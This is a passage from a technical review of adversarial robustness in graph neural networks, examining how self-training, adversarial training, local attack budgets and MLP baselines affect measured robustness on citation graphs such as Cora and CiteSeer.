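The original results also show that the GCN was far from a complete memoriser. Xu and colleagues trained and attacked it at several budgets, testing each trained version against each of several attack sizes. Under a 5% attack, the version trained at 5% had 5.9 percentage points less error than an undefended GCN. The advantage fell to 0.6 points under a 10% attack (32.1% error against 32.7%) and 0.1 under a 20% attack. A model that recalled its answers would have been equally accurate at every budget. Training at 20% gave better protection against large attacks, with 33.5% error instead of 40.2% under a 20% attack, but it raised the error on the clean graph from 18.1% to 21.3%.

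Some later researchers have changed their experiments because of these findings. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) cites the limits of the transductive setting and studies adversarial training in a fully inductive one. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who also test inductively, repeat the warning that self-training and adversarial training can give a false sense of robustness in transductive tests.

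### A network that can switch off its edges

A GCN always mixes a node's own features with those of its neighbours. Even if its weights had memorised a paper's correct label, enough false neighbours could change the prediction. Gosch and colleagues therefore used a more flexible architecture, the generalised PageRank GNN (GPRGNN), to test whether a trained model could memorise completely.

*Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (Chien, Peng and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPRGNN for a different purpose, to address two weaknesses of most GNNs. Most GNNs assume that linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, which is true of citation graphs but not of every network. They also tend to get worse as they combine information from further away, because repeated averaging makes all nodes look alike. GPRGNN addresses both problems by learning how much weight to give information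 from each distance.

The model has two parts. First, an MLP turns each node's features into a vector of class scores, without using the edges. These vectors are the rows of a matrix $H$. Second, the model spreads the scores along the edges and takes a weighted sum:

$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^{k}H$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, with the same weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ as a GCN. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ once mixes each node's scores with those of its neighbours, and multiplying $k$ times brings in nodes up to $k$ links away. A softmax turns $Z$ into class probabilities. The model learns the coefficients $\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_K$, which may be negative, together with the MLP. Gosch and colleagues use $K=10$.

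Several older models are special cases with fixed weights. If all the weight is on $\gamma_K$ and the MLP has no non-linearity, the result is a model called SGC, a GCN without non-linearities. If the weights shrink by a constant factor with each step, except for the last, the result is APPNP, which Gosch and colleagues also tested. The case that matters for memorisation is

$$\gamma=[1,0,\dots,0]$$

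Since $\hat{A}^0$ is the identity matrix, this gives $Z=H$. The output then comes from the MLP alone, so an attacker who changes edges changes $\hat{A}$ but not the output.

The weights don't have to be exactly these for the model to be robust. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the MLP has memorised the pseudo-labels, so that it outputs +1 for every paper with pseudo-label A and −1 for every paper with pseudo-label B. Paper $v$ and its two neighbours are all in class A. The attacker links $v$ to four papers in class B. With a plain average in place of the normalised sum, to keep the arithmetic simple, the neighbourhood of $v$ now has a mean of

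$$\frac{3-4}{7}\approx-0.14$$

A model with all its weight on $\gamma_1$, which is roughly a one-layer GCN, misclassifies $v$ even though its MLP has memorised the right answer. A model with $\gamma_0=0.9$ and $\gamma_1=0.1$ gives $v$ a score of $0.9-0.014\approx0.89$ and classifies it correctly. Because the mean is at least −1, the score can't fall below 0.8, however many false edges the attacker adds.

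The architecture allows this solution but doesn't require it. After ordinary training, a GPRGNN still depends heavily on the graph's edges. In one inductive test on Cora, a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget reduced its accuracy from 81.8% to 52.0%.

### Nearly perfect scores at a budget of 100%

Gosch and colleagues then trained a GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training on transductive graphs, and gave the training attack a budget of 100% of the edges. On Cora, which has about 5,000 edges, this allows roughly 5,000 changes. Such an attack can destroy most of the useful information in the edges, so training strongly favours a model that ignores them.

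They attacked the finished model with several methods at budgets from 1% to 100%. The table gives the model's accuracy on the clean graph and at the largest budget. Their version of FGSM flips one edge at a time, always choosing the edge that looks most damaging. GreedyRBCD is a greedy variant of PR-BCD.

| Dataset | Clean graph | PGD, 100% | PR-BCD, 100% | GreedyRBCD, 100% | FGSM, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
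| Cora | 82.0% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| CiteSeer | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The largest drop in accuracy in the table is 1.4 percentage points. At a budget of 10%, which is already large for this literature, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 0.3 points on any of the three graphs. DICE, a simple heuristic that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes, had no effect on Cora-ML even at a budget of 100%, and accuracy on CiteSeer rose by 0.1 points.

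By contrast, a GCN trained the same way lost accuracy rapidly as the attack grew, which is expected of a model that always averages over a node's neighbours. Pseudo-labels alone are therefore not enough for near-perfect robustness. The architecture must also be able to predict a node's label without relying on its edges, and the training must encourage this.

The attacks may have been too weak. The greedy methods did more damage than PGD, so PGD at least did not find the worst graph, and a better search might lower the scores further. But for weak attacks to explain the scores, that search would have to do much more damage than any of the five methods used. PR-BCD took about 30 points off an ordinarily trained GPRGNN at a quarter of this budget, although that was in the inductive setting.

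Gosch and colleagues conclude that the model imitates an MLP and has overfitted to the pseudo-labels. In their view, it has found a trivial solution to the test, much like the wrapper, but through ordinary training. The scores clearly support the claim that it imitates an MLP. To judge whether it has overfitted, it helps to look at how MLPs trained on pseudo-labels behave without an attack.

### MLPs that learn from a graph network

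*Graph-less Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trained a GNN and then trained an MLP on the GNN's predictions, a technique called knowledge distillation. The aim was faster prediction, since a GNN has to fetch the data of a node's neighbours, their neighbours and so on, while an MLP needs only the node's own data. On two large graphs, the MLP made predictions 146 to 273 times faster than the GNN.

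The procedure is very close to self-training. The teacher GNN, GraphSAGE, produces a probability for each class at each node, and the student MLP learns to match these probabilities from the node's features. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the true labels as targets helped little, so in the reported results the student trains only on the teacher's predictions. The procedure involves no attacker or adversarial training, so it provides useful independent evidence about what pseudo-labels can do.

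In the transductive setting, the student trains on the teacher's predictions for the test nodes. On Cora, the student and the teacher both reached 80.5% accuracy, against 59.2% for an MLP of the same size trained on the labels. The student never uses edges, so its accuracy would stay at 80.5% under any edge attack after training. It would therefore count as a perfect defence in a transductive evasion test, although the method was designed to make predictions faster.

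Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, with a big student, the transductive experiment may be no more than a "sanity check". A large enough student can fit whatever targets it receives, so its accuracy on those same nodes is weak evidence of what it has learned.

They therefore ran a second experiment in which they removed 20% of the test nodes, with all their edges, before training either model. The student received the teacher's predictions for the other 80%. They then measured accuracy separately on the test nodes the student had seen in training and on the removed ones. The results below are averages over ten runs. A-computer, A-photo and Products are graphs that link products customers buy together.

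| Dataset | Student, seen nodes | Student, new nodes | Teacher, seen nodes | Teacher, new nodes | Plain MLP, new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.4% | 73.8% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| CiteSeer | 69.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% | 69.8% | 60.1% |
| PubMed | 74.8% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 66.9% |
| A-computer | 82.6% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 67.8% |
| A-photo | 92.7% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 79.4% |
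| Products | 75.9% | 75.2% | 76.5% | 76.9% | 63.7% |

On Cora, the student was 5.6 points less accurate on new papers than on seen ones. The teacher was 2.5 points more accurate on the new papers, so they were not harder. The student went from 0.6 points ahead of the teacher on seen papers to 7.5 points behind it on new ones. Part of the student's accuracy on seen papers therefore came from memorising the answers for those papers.

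But memorisation was the smaller part of the gain. On new papers, for which the student had never received a teacher prediction, it still beat the plain MLP by 14.7 points, compared with 20.4 on seen papers. About 72% of the benefit of the teacher's predictions carried over. On the other five graphs in the table, between 85% and 95% carried over, and on CiteSeer there was no visible gap between seen and new papers. Most of what these students learned was a general rule linking features to classes.

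The results were different on a seventh graph, ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers. The student reached 60.5% on new papers. Its accuracy on seen papers is uncertain, because the published table gives 71.5% but the differences printed next to it imply about 66.4%, so the gap is either 6 or 11 points. The teacher had almost the same accuracy on both groups. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the student the features of each paper's direct neighbours, it scored 69.8% on seen papers and 68.8% on new ones. This removed most of the gap, which suggests that the student had been using memory to make up for information missing from a paper's own features.

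They also measured how much of the graph's structure ended up in the student's answers. Let $\hat{Y}$ contain the predicted probabilities, with one row per node, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of node degrees. The measure is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\hat{Y}^{\top}A\hat{Y})}{\mathrm{Tr}(\hat{Y}^{\top}D\hat{Y})}$$

This measure is close to 1 when linked nodes receive the same predictions. On Cora it was 0.93 for the teacher, 0.70 for the plain MLP and 0.89 for the student. The student's predictions follow the citation links closely even though it has no access to them, so that information can only have come from the teacher, through the targets.

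Researchers are still studying what such students fail to learn. In *Distilling Graph Geometry*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from the method of Zhang and colleagues and argue that the hard cases are often boundary nodes, whose surroundings differ from those of the nodes they are linked to. The GNN's output for such a node depends on the links in a way that is hard to infer from features. If that is right, a student can memorise the teacher's answer for a boundary node it has seen, but will often miss the answer for a new one.

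### Stored answers or a rule that ignores edges

A flat line in a transductive evasion test may therefore mean either that the model recalls stored answers or that it applies a general rule that uses only features. Neither depends on edges. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes MLPs as having "infinite robustness against structure perturbations" for this reason, and under an evasion attack this holds whether or not the MLP has memorised anything.

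A plain MLP trained on 140 labels would also produce a flat line on Cora, but at a little under 60% accuracy. The GPRGNN stayed above 80% even when the attacker had made as many changes as there were edges. The extra 20 points or so must have come from the pseudo-labels. Not all of that gain has to be memorisation, however, because the student models trained by Zhang and colleagues also learned from pseudo-labels and kept most of their advantage on new nodes.

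The GPRGNN's almost perfect robustness on CiteSeer, where it dropped by at most 0.8 points, could have arisen with little or no memorisation. The student MLPs on CiteSeer were equally accurate on seen and new papers, and a GPRGNN that had learned the same kind of rule would have produced the same flat line. This doesn't refute the explanation of Gosch and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in their training, and a 100% attack budget might well encourage more memorisation than ordinary distillation does. But the near-perfect scores they report all come from nodes whose pseudo-labels the model had trained on, so those scores can't distinguish memorisation from a learned rule.

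Comparing the same trained model's accuracy on seen and new nodes would show whether it relies on a general rule or on memory. This doesn't need an attack, because the line is flat. On Cora, a GPRGNN that relied on a general rule would score about 82% on new papers too. One that relied entirely on memory would do no better on them than a plain MLP, at around 59%. A mixture like the one in the student MLPs would score in the low to mid 70s.

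During training, new nodes are missing their features and edges as well as their pseudo-labels. A stricter test would keep the whole graph but train the second model on the pseudo-labels of only a random half of the test nodes. The experimenter would then compare robust accuracy on the two halves. Any consistent difference would be due to whether a node's own pseudo-label was used in training. If there were no difference, the model would not be memorising its pseudo-labels to any useful extent, and its robustness would come from a rule that makes little use of the graph.

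## Robustness gained by ignoring the edges

An MLP ignores the edges, so edge attacks cannot affect its predictions, even for new nodes. An inductive test therefore rules out memorised answers, but not robustness that a model gains by ignoring the edges. Such a model should also lose the accuracy that genuine edges provide, so an MLP is the natural baseline for any defence.

### The MLP as a baseline

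Let $m$ be an MLP's accuracy and $r(\Delta)$ a GNN's robust accuracy at budget $\Delta$. While $r(\Delta)$ is above $m$, the GNN benefits from the edges despite the attack. Once $r(\Delta)$ falls below $m$, ignoring the edges and using the MLP would give higher accuracy.

In the inductive tests by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, a budget of about 5% pushed many GNNs below the MLP, including some built to be robust. The exception was SoftMedian, which replaces the weighted sum over a node's neighbours with an approximate median. It fell below the MLP only at budgets of at least 20%.

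Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, found much the same with adaptive attacks on single nodes of Cora-ML and CiteSeer. Only SoftMedian and two other defences, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, were clearly more robust than an undefended GCN, and all three fell below the MLP as the budget grew. Hou and colleagues show that the three share a weakness, which is that they pull linked nodes towards each other with a force that does not depend on how different the nodes are. A single false edge between very different nodes therefore does limited damage, but the effects of many false edges add up. In their own model, the force shrinks in proportion to $1-y/\tau$ as the difference $y$ between two linked nodes grows, and is zero once $y$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The model therefore ignores edges between the most different nodes, which are the most suspicious,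 and keeps the rest.

### How much a global budget allows

Whether a GNN can beat the MLP under attack depends heavily on the budget, and common budgets are larger than they sound. On Cora-ML, according to Gosch and colleagues, a 5% global budget allows 798 edge changes, while the average paper has 5.68 links and most have fewer than three. (The figure of 798 appears to count each edge twice. A graph of 2,810 papers with that average has about 7,980 edges, and 5% of those is 399.)

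An attacker with a global budget can still concentrate the changes on a few nodes. If a paper has two genuine links, three false ones outnumber them, so even 399 changes are enough to target 133 such papers, or more if some of the false links join two targeted papers. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD, most of the nodes they successfully attacked had received more changes than they had links.

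Researchers who attack one node at a time usually allow much smaller budgets. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) calls a budget small to moderate if it covers at most half of a node's links, and large if it covers between half and all of them. The June 2026 survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* questions whether real attackers can change arbitrary edges at all.

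### LR-BCD, an attack with local budgets

Gosch and colleagues therefore designed an attack that targets many nodes at once but also limits the changes at each node. They call it locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent (LR-BCD). It extends PR-BCD, whose projection onto the global budget becomes very expensive to compute exactly once every node has its own limit. LR-BCD replaces the projection with a greedy rule, and the attack runs as follows:

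1. As in PR-BCD, take a random block of node pairs (500,000 on the smaller graphs and 3 million on ogbn-arxiv) and update each pair's score along the gradient.
2. Sort the candidate changes from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and accept a change to the pair $(u,v)$ only if the global budget, the local budget of $u$ and the local budget of $v$ all have room for it. Subtract its score, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, from all three.
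4. Repeat for 400 rounds in total, replacing the unpromising pairs each time.
5. Discretise the result by going through the sorted list once more, with each accepted change now counting as one whole edge.

Suppose the global budget is 2, and nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ have local budgets of 2, 1 and 3. In the final pass, the sorted candidates are $(a,b)$, $(b,c)$ and $(a,c)$. The attack accepts $(a,b)$, which uses up $b$'s local budget, so it skips $(b,c)$. It then accepts $(a,c)$ and stops because it has reached the global budget. Without local budgets, it would have accepted $(a,b)$ and $(b,c)$.

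The greedy rule does not seem to weaken the attack. Without local budgets, LR-BCD did about as much damage on Cora-ML as PR-BCD. With them, it did less, but it still reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy on new Cora-ML papers from 82.5% to 48.5% at a global budget of 25%, compared with 38.0% for PR-BCD. The genetic search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues later did consistently more damage than LR-BCD under local budgets.

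Gosch and colleagues set the local budget to half a node's degree, or a quarter on ogbn-arxiv, rounded down. A paper with one link therefore gets a budget of zero, so the attacker can neither delete that link nor add a false one. On ogbn-arxiv, the same applies to every paper with up to three links. The rounding protects many of the most vulnerable nodes from direct changes, although the attacker can still alter their neighbours' links. This may explain part of the gap between the two attacks.

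There is no general rule for choosing a local budget. Gosch and colleagues leave the choice to experts in each application, because the right budget depends on how many changes a node can undergo before its correct label changes, which is rarely known for real data. Some later work omits local budgets. *Poisoning × Evasion*, for example, uses a single global budget and notes that adding finer limits would be straightforward.

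### What GPRGNN learns from each attack

The choice of budget also affects what a model learns in adversarial training. This is easy to see in GPRGNN, which learns a separate weight $\gamma_k$ for the class scores that arrive after $k$ steps along the edges. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN inductively on CiteSeer, Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed with a global budget of 20%, once with PR-BCD and once with LR-BCD.

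With PR-BCD, the weights $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ stood out on all four graphs, $\gamma_4$ was smaller, and the odd-numbered weights were close to zero. Gosch and colleagues argue that $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_4$, like $\gamma_0$, mostly carry information about the node itself, because for these two weights the information travels to a neighbour and back. This is only partly right. In a graph where every node has two links and, as in GPRGNN, also counts as its own neighbour, a node's own scores make up a third of what it receives after two steps, its direct neighbours' scores make up four ninths, and the scores of nodes two links away make up the rest.

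The signs of the weights matter too, and the model's spectral filter shows their combined effect. Any set of scores over the nodes is a mixture of patterns, the eigenvectors of the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$. In a pattern whose eigenvalue $\lambda$ is close to 1, linked nodes have similar values. In a pattern with a low or negative eigenvalue, values differ sharply across links. GPRGNN multiplies each pattern by

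$$g(\lambda)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\lambda^k$$

An ordinary GNN on a citation graph is a low-pass filter. It in effect averages over neighbours, which keeps the smooth patterns and suppresses the rest. An MLP has $g(\lambda)=1$ everywhere, so it treats all patterns alike.

Training with PR-BCD turned GPRGNN from a low-pass filter into a high-pass one, which suppresses smooth patterns. For example, the invented weights $\gamma_0=0.7$ and $\gamma_2=-0.3$ multiply the smoothest pattern by 0.4 and a pattern with $\lambda=0$ by 0.7. The negative $\gamma_2$ subtracts some of what a node has in common with its surroundings, so the model suppresses the information that edges usually provide. Gosch and colleagues point out that the learned weights closely resemble those that Chien and colleagues had found for graphs with uninformative edges. Such weights are reasonable for this training, since an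 attacker with a large global budget can make the edges uninformative.

With LR-BCD training, by contrast, the filter remained broadly low-pass but let through a wider range of patterns, so the model continued to use each node's neighbours. The same difference appeared on the Karate Club graph, a small social network, where the model trained without local budgets almost ignored the links. Gosch and colleagues describe such a model as very robust but not very useful as a GNN.

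### When an unchanged prediction is wrong

A model that keeps its prediction under a heavy attack has succeeded only if the prediction is still correct. If an attacker replaces all of a node's links, the new graph may be better evidence for a different class. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) call a model over-robust when it keeps its prediction even though the correct class has changed.

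Measuring this requires knowing the correct answer for every possible graph, so they generated synthetic graphs from a known random process. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Nodes of the same class are linked with probability 0.63% and nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, values chosen to match Cora. Each node has 21 features drawn from a bell curve around its class average. The two averages are $K$ standard deviations apart, so a larger $K$ means more informative features. They sampled ten training graphs for each $K$ and tested the models on 1,000 new nodes per graph, added one at a time.

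Because the process is known, the best possible classifier is also known. It picks the most likely class given the features, edges and known labels, and its answer is treated as correct. Each link to a class-A node multiplies the odds in favour of A by about $0.63/0.15=4.2$, and each link to a class-B node divides them by the same number. A new node with three A links and one B link therefore has odds of $4.2^2\approx 18$ to 1 for A from its links alone. If an attacker adds three more B links, the odds become 4.2 to 1 for B. Unless the features favour A by more than 4.2 to 1, the correct answer is now B, and a model that still answers A is over-robust.

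The table shows how well the reference classifier does with and without edges, and how often its prediction changes when the attacker links each target node to nodes of the other class.

| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and edges | Answer changes: 1 added edge | Answer changes: as many as the node's degree | Answer changes: degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 60.0% | 100% |
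| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

Where edges matter most, an attack budget slightly above a node's degree is enough to change the correct answer for nearly every node. A model that is perfectly robust at that budget is therefore nearly always wrong on the attacked graph. Even a single added edge changes the correct answer for about one node in ten.

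To measure over-robustness in trained models, the team compared the number of changes that leave a prediction the same with the number that leave both the prediction and the correct answer the same. If a model's prediction stays the same through ten changes on average, but the correct answer stays the same through only seven of them, 30% of the model's measured robustness is over-robustness. With a budget equal to each node's degree, the share for a GCN at $K=0.5$ was 30.3%. The upper limit is the share for an MLP, which was 43% at $K=0.1$. All the GNNs they tested were close to this limit.

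These shares depend on the attack, and they come from a deliberately weak one that links each target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. Under Nettack, a stronger attack that optimises its choice of edges, the GCN's share at $K=0.5$ fell to 11.4%, because the model's prediction more often changed before the correct answer did. Under strong attacks, the models also ranked in the same order whether or not the ranking took over-robustness into account, whereas under weak attacks the order could change. A comparison of defences under strong attacks may therefore be sound even if its budgets are too large.

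Label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges, can reduce over-robustness. Adding it to the GCN lowered the share of over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues also prove that, for a newly added node, the most accurate possible classifier is neither over-robust nor vulnerable to attack in their sense. Greater robustness therefore need not reduce accuracy, provided that robustness means predictions follow the correct label rather than merely stay the same.

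Over-robustness is harder to judge on real graphs, because nobody knows the process that generated them. In an inductive test on Cora-ML with a similar weak attack, a GCN's prediction for a paper with one link typically survived more than ten changes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they cannot measure this.

The concept of over-robustness also has a problem, because new links don't always change the correct answer. A paper on genetics is still about genetics after someone adds ten false citations to it. The correct answer changes only if the new links are genuine evidence, as with the payment account sold to a fraudster. Over-robustness is therefore clearly a mistake when nodes really do change, but not when every change is an attack.

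### Are features a legitimate defence?

One could reply that relying on features is not a problem. If a model classifies new nodes accurately and attackers cannot fool it, its owner has little reason to care whether it uses edges. In the synthetic graphs with $K=5$, ignoring the edges lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point and gives complete protection.

This is a good argument when the nodes are new, and the GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD partly supports it. Its clean accuracy on new Cora papers was 79.9%, about two points below an ordinarily trained GPRGNN's. An attack with a 25% budget still reduced its accuracy to 66.3%, so it had not become an MLP. On Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed it was also slightly more robust than the version trained with LR-BCD, even when the test attack was LR-BCD, although the differences are within the margin of error. Training with LR-BCD's local budgets kept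 the edges in use but did not clearly improve robustness.

But if features provide the protection, a defence should have to beat the best model that uses only features. A plain MLP trained on a few labels is too weak a baseline. GPRGNN was trained with pseudo-labels, so the MLP should be too. The distilled MLP of Zhang and colleagues scored 73.8% on new Cora papers, while GPRGNN scored 66.3% under the 25% attack. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different splits and training procedures, but it suggests that a simpler model might have scored higher at that attack budget.

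The better choice of model depends on how often attacks happen. Taking the same figures at face value, the adversarially trained GPRGNN is 6.1 points better than the distilled MLP on the clean graph and 7.5 points worse under the attack, so its average accuracy is higher if the graph is under attack less than about 45% of the time. For the ordinarily trained GPRGNN, whose accuracy fell from 81.8% to 52.0%, the threshold is about 27%. If attacks are only occasional, ignoring the edges would therefore lower average accuracy.

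Some recent defences combine a GNN with an MLP to get both the accuracy of using edges and the robustness of ignoring them. *β-GNN* (2025) learns how much weight to give each model. Its GCN version reached 83.2% accuracy on the clean Cora graph, compared with 83.6% for the GCN alone. With five edge changes per target on PubMed, *β-GNN* raised the accuracy of GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, from 71.7% to 84.3%. The MLP in *Less is More* (2025) has a similar role, and the paper attributes part of its model's robustness to a view of the data that does not depend on edges. The model did worse than its competitors on the clean Cora graph but better as the attack grew, as would be expected if it relied heavily on node features.

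Reporting a GNN's gain over an MLP makes this visible. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports this gain for guarantees against poisoning, and finds that almost all of its GNNs beat the MLP at small and medium budgets when the attacker alters only unlabelled nodes. For evasion, Gosch and colleagues compared GPRGNN with an MLP on ogbn-arxiv. After adversarial training with LR-BCD at a 10% budget, an attacker needed twice as many edge changes to push GPRGNN's accuracy below the MLP's as after ordinary training.

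## What robustness remains when test nodes are unseen

To find out what adversarial training achieves without leakage, Gosch and colleagues repeated it in the inductive setting. They drew 20 labelled papers per class for training, 20 more per class for validation, and a test set of 10% of all papers that kept the classes in proportion. The remaining papers stayed in the training graph without labels. They ran all experiments on three random splits.

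CiteSeer, for example, has 2,110 papers in six classes. Each split has 120 labelled training papers, about 1,660 unlabelled papers and about 210 test papers. Pseudo-labelling the unlabelled papers gives self-training about 15 times as many targets as the labelled papers alone, none of them for test papers.

LR-BCD, the attack with local budgets, can make about 90 edge changes against CiteSeer's test papers with a 25% global budget. The attack reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 45.3%, but reduced that of a GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training only from 73.7% to 70.1%. SoftMedian, the strongest earlier defence in the comparison, had 61.5% accuracy under the same attack.

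Some robustness therefore carries over to new nodes, but accuracy no longer stays nearly flat under attack, as it did in the transductive tests. In those tests, a 25% attack with PR-BCD, which has no local budgets, lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In the inductive tests, a GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD lost 13.6 points on Cora, 13.5 on Cora-ML and 8.3 on CiteSeer. Unseen nodes may not explain the whole difference, since the transductive models were trained against a 100% budget and the inductive ones against 20%. Inductive training at 100% might also keep accuracy flat, but the model would then have to classify new papers from their features, because it would have no memorised labels for them. The loss was smallest on CiteSeer, where the distilled MLPs had also shown no gap between seen and new papers.

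### Where the improvement comes from

The best GPRGNN differs from the GCN in its architecture, its use of pseudo-labels and its adversarial training. Appendix tables by Gosch and colleagues separate these three changes. The table below gives the GCN's accuracy under LR-BCD at a 25% budget, and how many percentage points higher each version of GPRGNN scored.

| Graph | Ordinary GCN | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
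|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 45.3% | +5.5 | +18.4 | +24.8 |
| Cora | 47.9% | +13.8 | +19.7 | +22.1 |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | +8.6 | +17.0 | +25.9 |
| PubMed | 52.8% | +1.2 | +9.0 | +21.9 |

Averaged over the four graphs, switching to GPRGNN adds 7.3 points, self-training another 8.8 and adversarial training another 7.7. These shares vary a lot between graphs. The architecture accounts for more than half of the total gain on Cora, and adversarial training accounts for more than half on PubMed. The shares might also differ if adversarial training were added before self-training, but these tables don't include that combination.

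Self-training raised GPRGNN's robust accuracy by between 5.9 and 12.9 points on papers that never had a pseudo-label, so leakage cannot explain all of its benefit in the transductive setting. The GCN results are more direct evidence, because a GCN was the main model in the transductive four-way comparison. On unseen CiteSeer papers, self-training alone improved the GCN by 9.2 points under the same attack, and adding adversarial training brought the improvement to 10.9. The corresponding figures are 9.4 and 10.4 on Cora, 7.3 and 10.9 on Cora-ML, and 5.1 and 7.9 on PubMed. On all four datasets, self-training alone gave most of the improvement, the same pattern that Gosch and colleagues had attributed to leakage in the transductive comparison.

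The larger number of training examples remains the most likely explanation, but memory could also contribute. A model may memorise the classes of training papers and use them to classify a new paper that cites them. This use of memory is legitimate because the training papers are available. It gives some protection against false links further away in the graph, but none against false links to the new paper itself.

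Adversarial training helps more when the attacker has no local budgets. Under PR-BCD at 25%, training against that attack added 5.5 to 18.0 points on top of self-training, compared with 2.4 to 12.9 points when both the training and the attack used LR-BCD. Adversarially trained GPRGNN also did better outside citation networks, with 62.8% accuracy under LR-BCD on WikiCS, a graph of linked Wikipedia articles, compared with 49.7% after ordinary training.

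### How much three splits can establish

The results come from only three splits with small test sets. Each CiteSeer split has about 210 test papers, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points from chance. Gosch and colleagues report that the best GPRGNN has a 24.8-point advantage on CiteSeer, with a standard error of 4.2 points. With three splits, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 7 to 43 points. The advantage is real, but its size is very uncertain. The ordinarily trained GPRGNN's advantages on CiteSeer and PubMed are compatible with zero.

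The separate contribution of adversarial training is harder to judge, because the published errors apply to the gap from the GCN, not to the gain from training the GPRGNN adversarially. On Cora, that gain is 2.4 points and could easily be noise. The better evidence is that the gain is positive on all four graphs and under both attacks.

Other results in the same appendix show how much the accuracies can vary. In a further comparison on CiteSeer, the adversarially trained GPRGNN has an accuracy of 64.6% under the 25% LR-BCD attack, instead of 70.1%. The GCN's accuracy is also lower, at 41.7%, so the gap between them barely changes. On the clean Cora graph, ChebNetII, another GNN that learns how to weight distant neighbours, was 2.3 points more accurate than the ordinary GCN after self-training alone. After both self-training and adversarial training with LR-BCD, it was 6.7 points less accurate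 than that GCN, with a standard error of 9.6, so training probably failed on at least one split.

*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) reports an independent rerun of the same models on Cora with the same split design. Under LR-BCD at 25%, the ordinary GPRGNN beat the GCN by 4.4 points, the self-trained GPRGNN by 9.0 and the GPRGNN with both treatments by 13.6. The order is the same as in Gosch and colleagues' results, but the total is well below their 22.1 points. One possible reason is that Lee and Park searched for the most damaging attack settings. Self-training improved the GCN by 9.5 points, almost exactly the original figure.

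### Adversarial training without pseudo-labels

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (December 2024) includes the missing combination, adversarial training alone. The paper uses the inductive split design of Gosch and colleagues and includes a comparison on CiteSeer without self-training. It covers GPRGNN and APPNP, which uses fixed weights for information from nodes at each distance.

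| Model | Training | Clean graph | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | Ordinary | 70.9% | 56.0% |
| APPNP | Adversarial, LR-BCD | 72.0% | 57.8% |
| APPNP | Subspace energy | 74.0% | 65.2% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial, LR-BCD | 59.3% | 53.8% |
| GPRGNN | Subspace energy | 72.9% | 67.9% |

Adversarial training alone improved APPNP by 1.7 points and GPRGNN by 8.7, whereas it had sometimes done harm in the transductive GCN experiments. The GPRGNN result is weak evidence because something went wrong with the baseline. The baseline's clean accuracy was 59.6%, far below the 74.2% that Gosch and colleagues obtained without self-training, and no better than that of a plain MLP on new CiteSeer papers.

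The last row for each model is the paper's own method. It rests on the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_n$ of the adjacency matrix, which measure the strength of the independent patterns that make up the matrix. Graph subspace energy is the sum of these values over a chosen range:

$$E(k_1,k_2)=\sigma_{k_1}+\sigma_{k_1+1}+\dots+\sigma_{k_2}$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the first and last positions in the range, which the method sets as fractions of $n$. For example, four nodes with a single edge have singular values of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Linking the other two nodes changes them to 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the sum over the full range rises from 2 to 4. In the paper's experiments on Cora, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, this energy increases with attack strength. This is partly to be expected, because the squares of the singular values add up to twice the number of edges, so attacks that add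 edges raise this sum whether or not the new edges do any damage.

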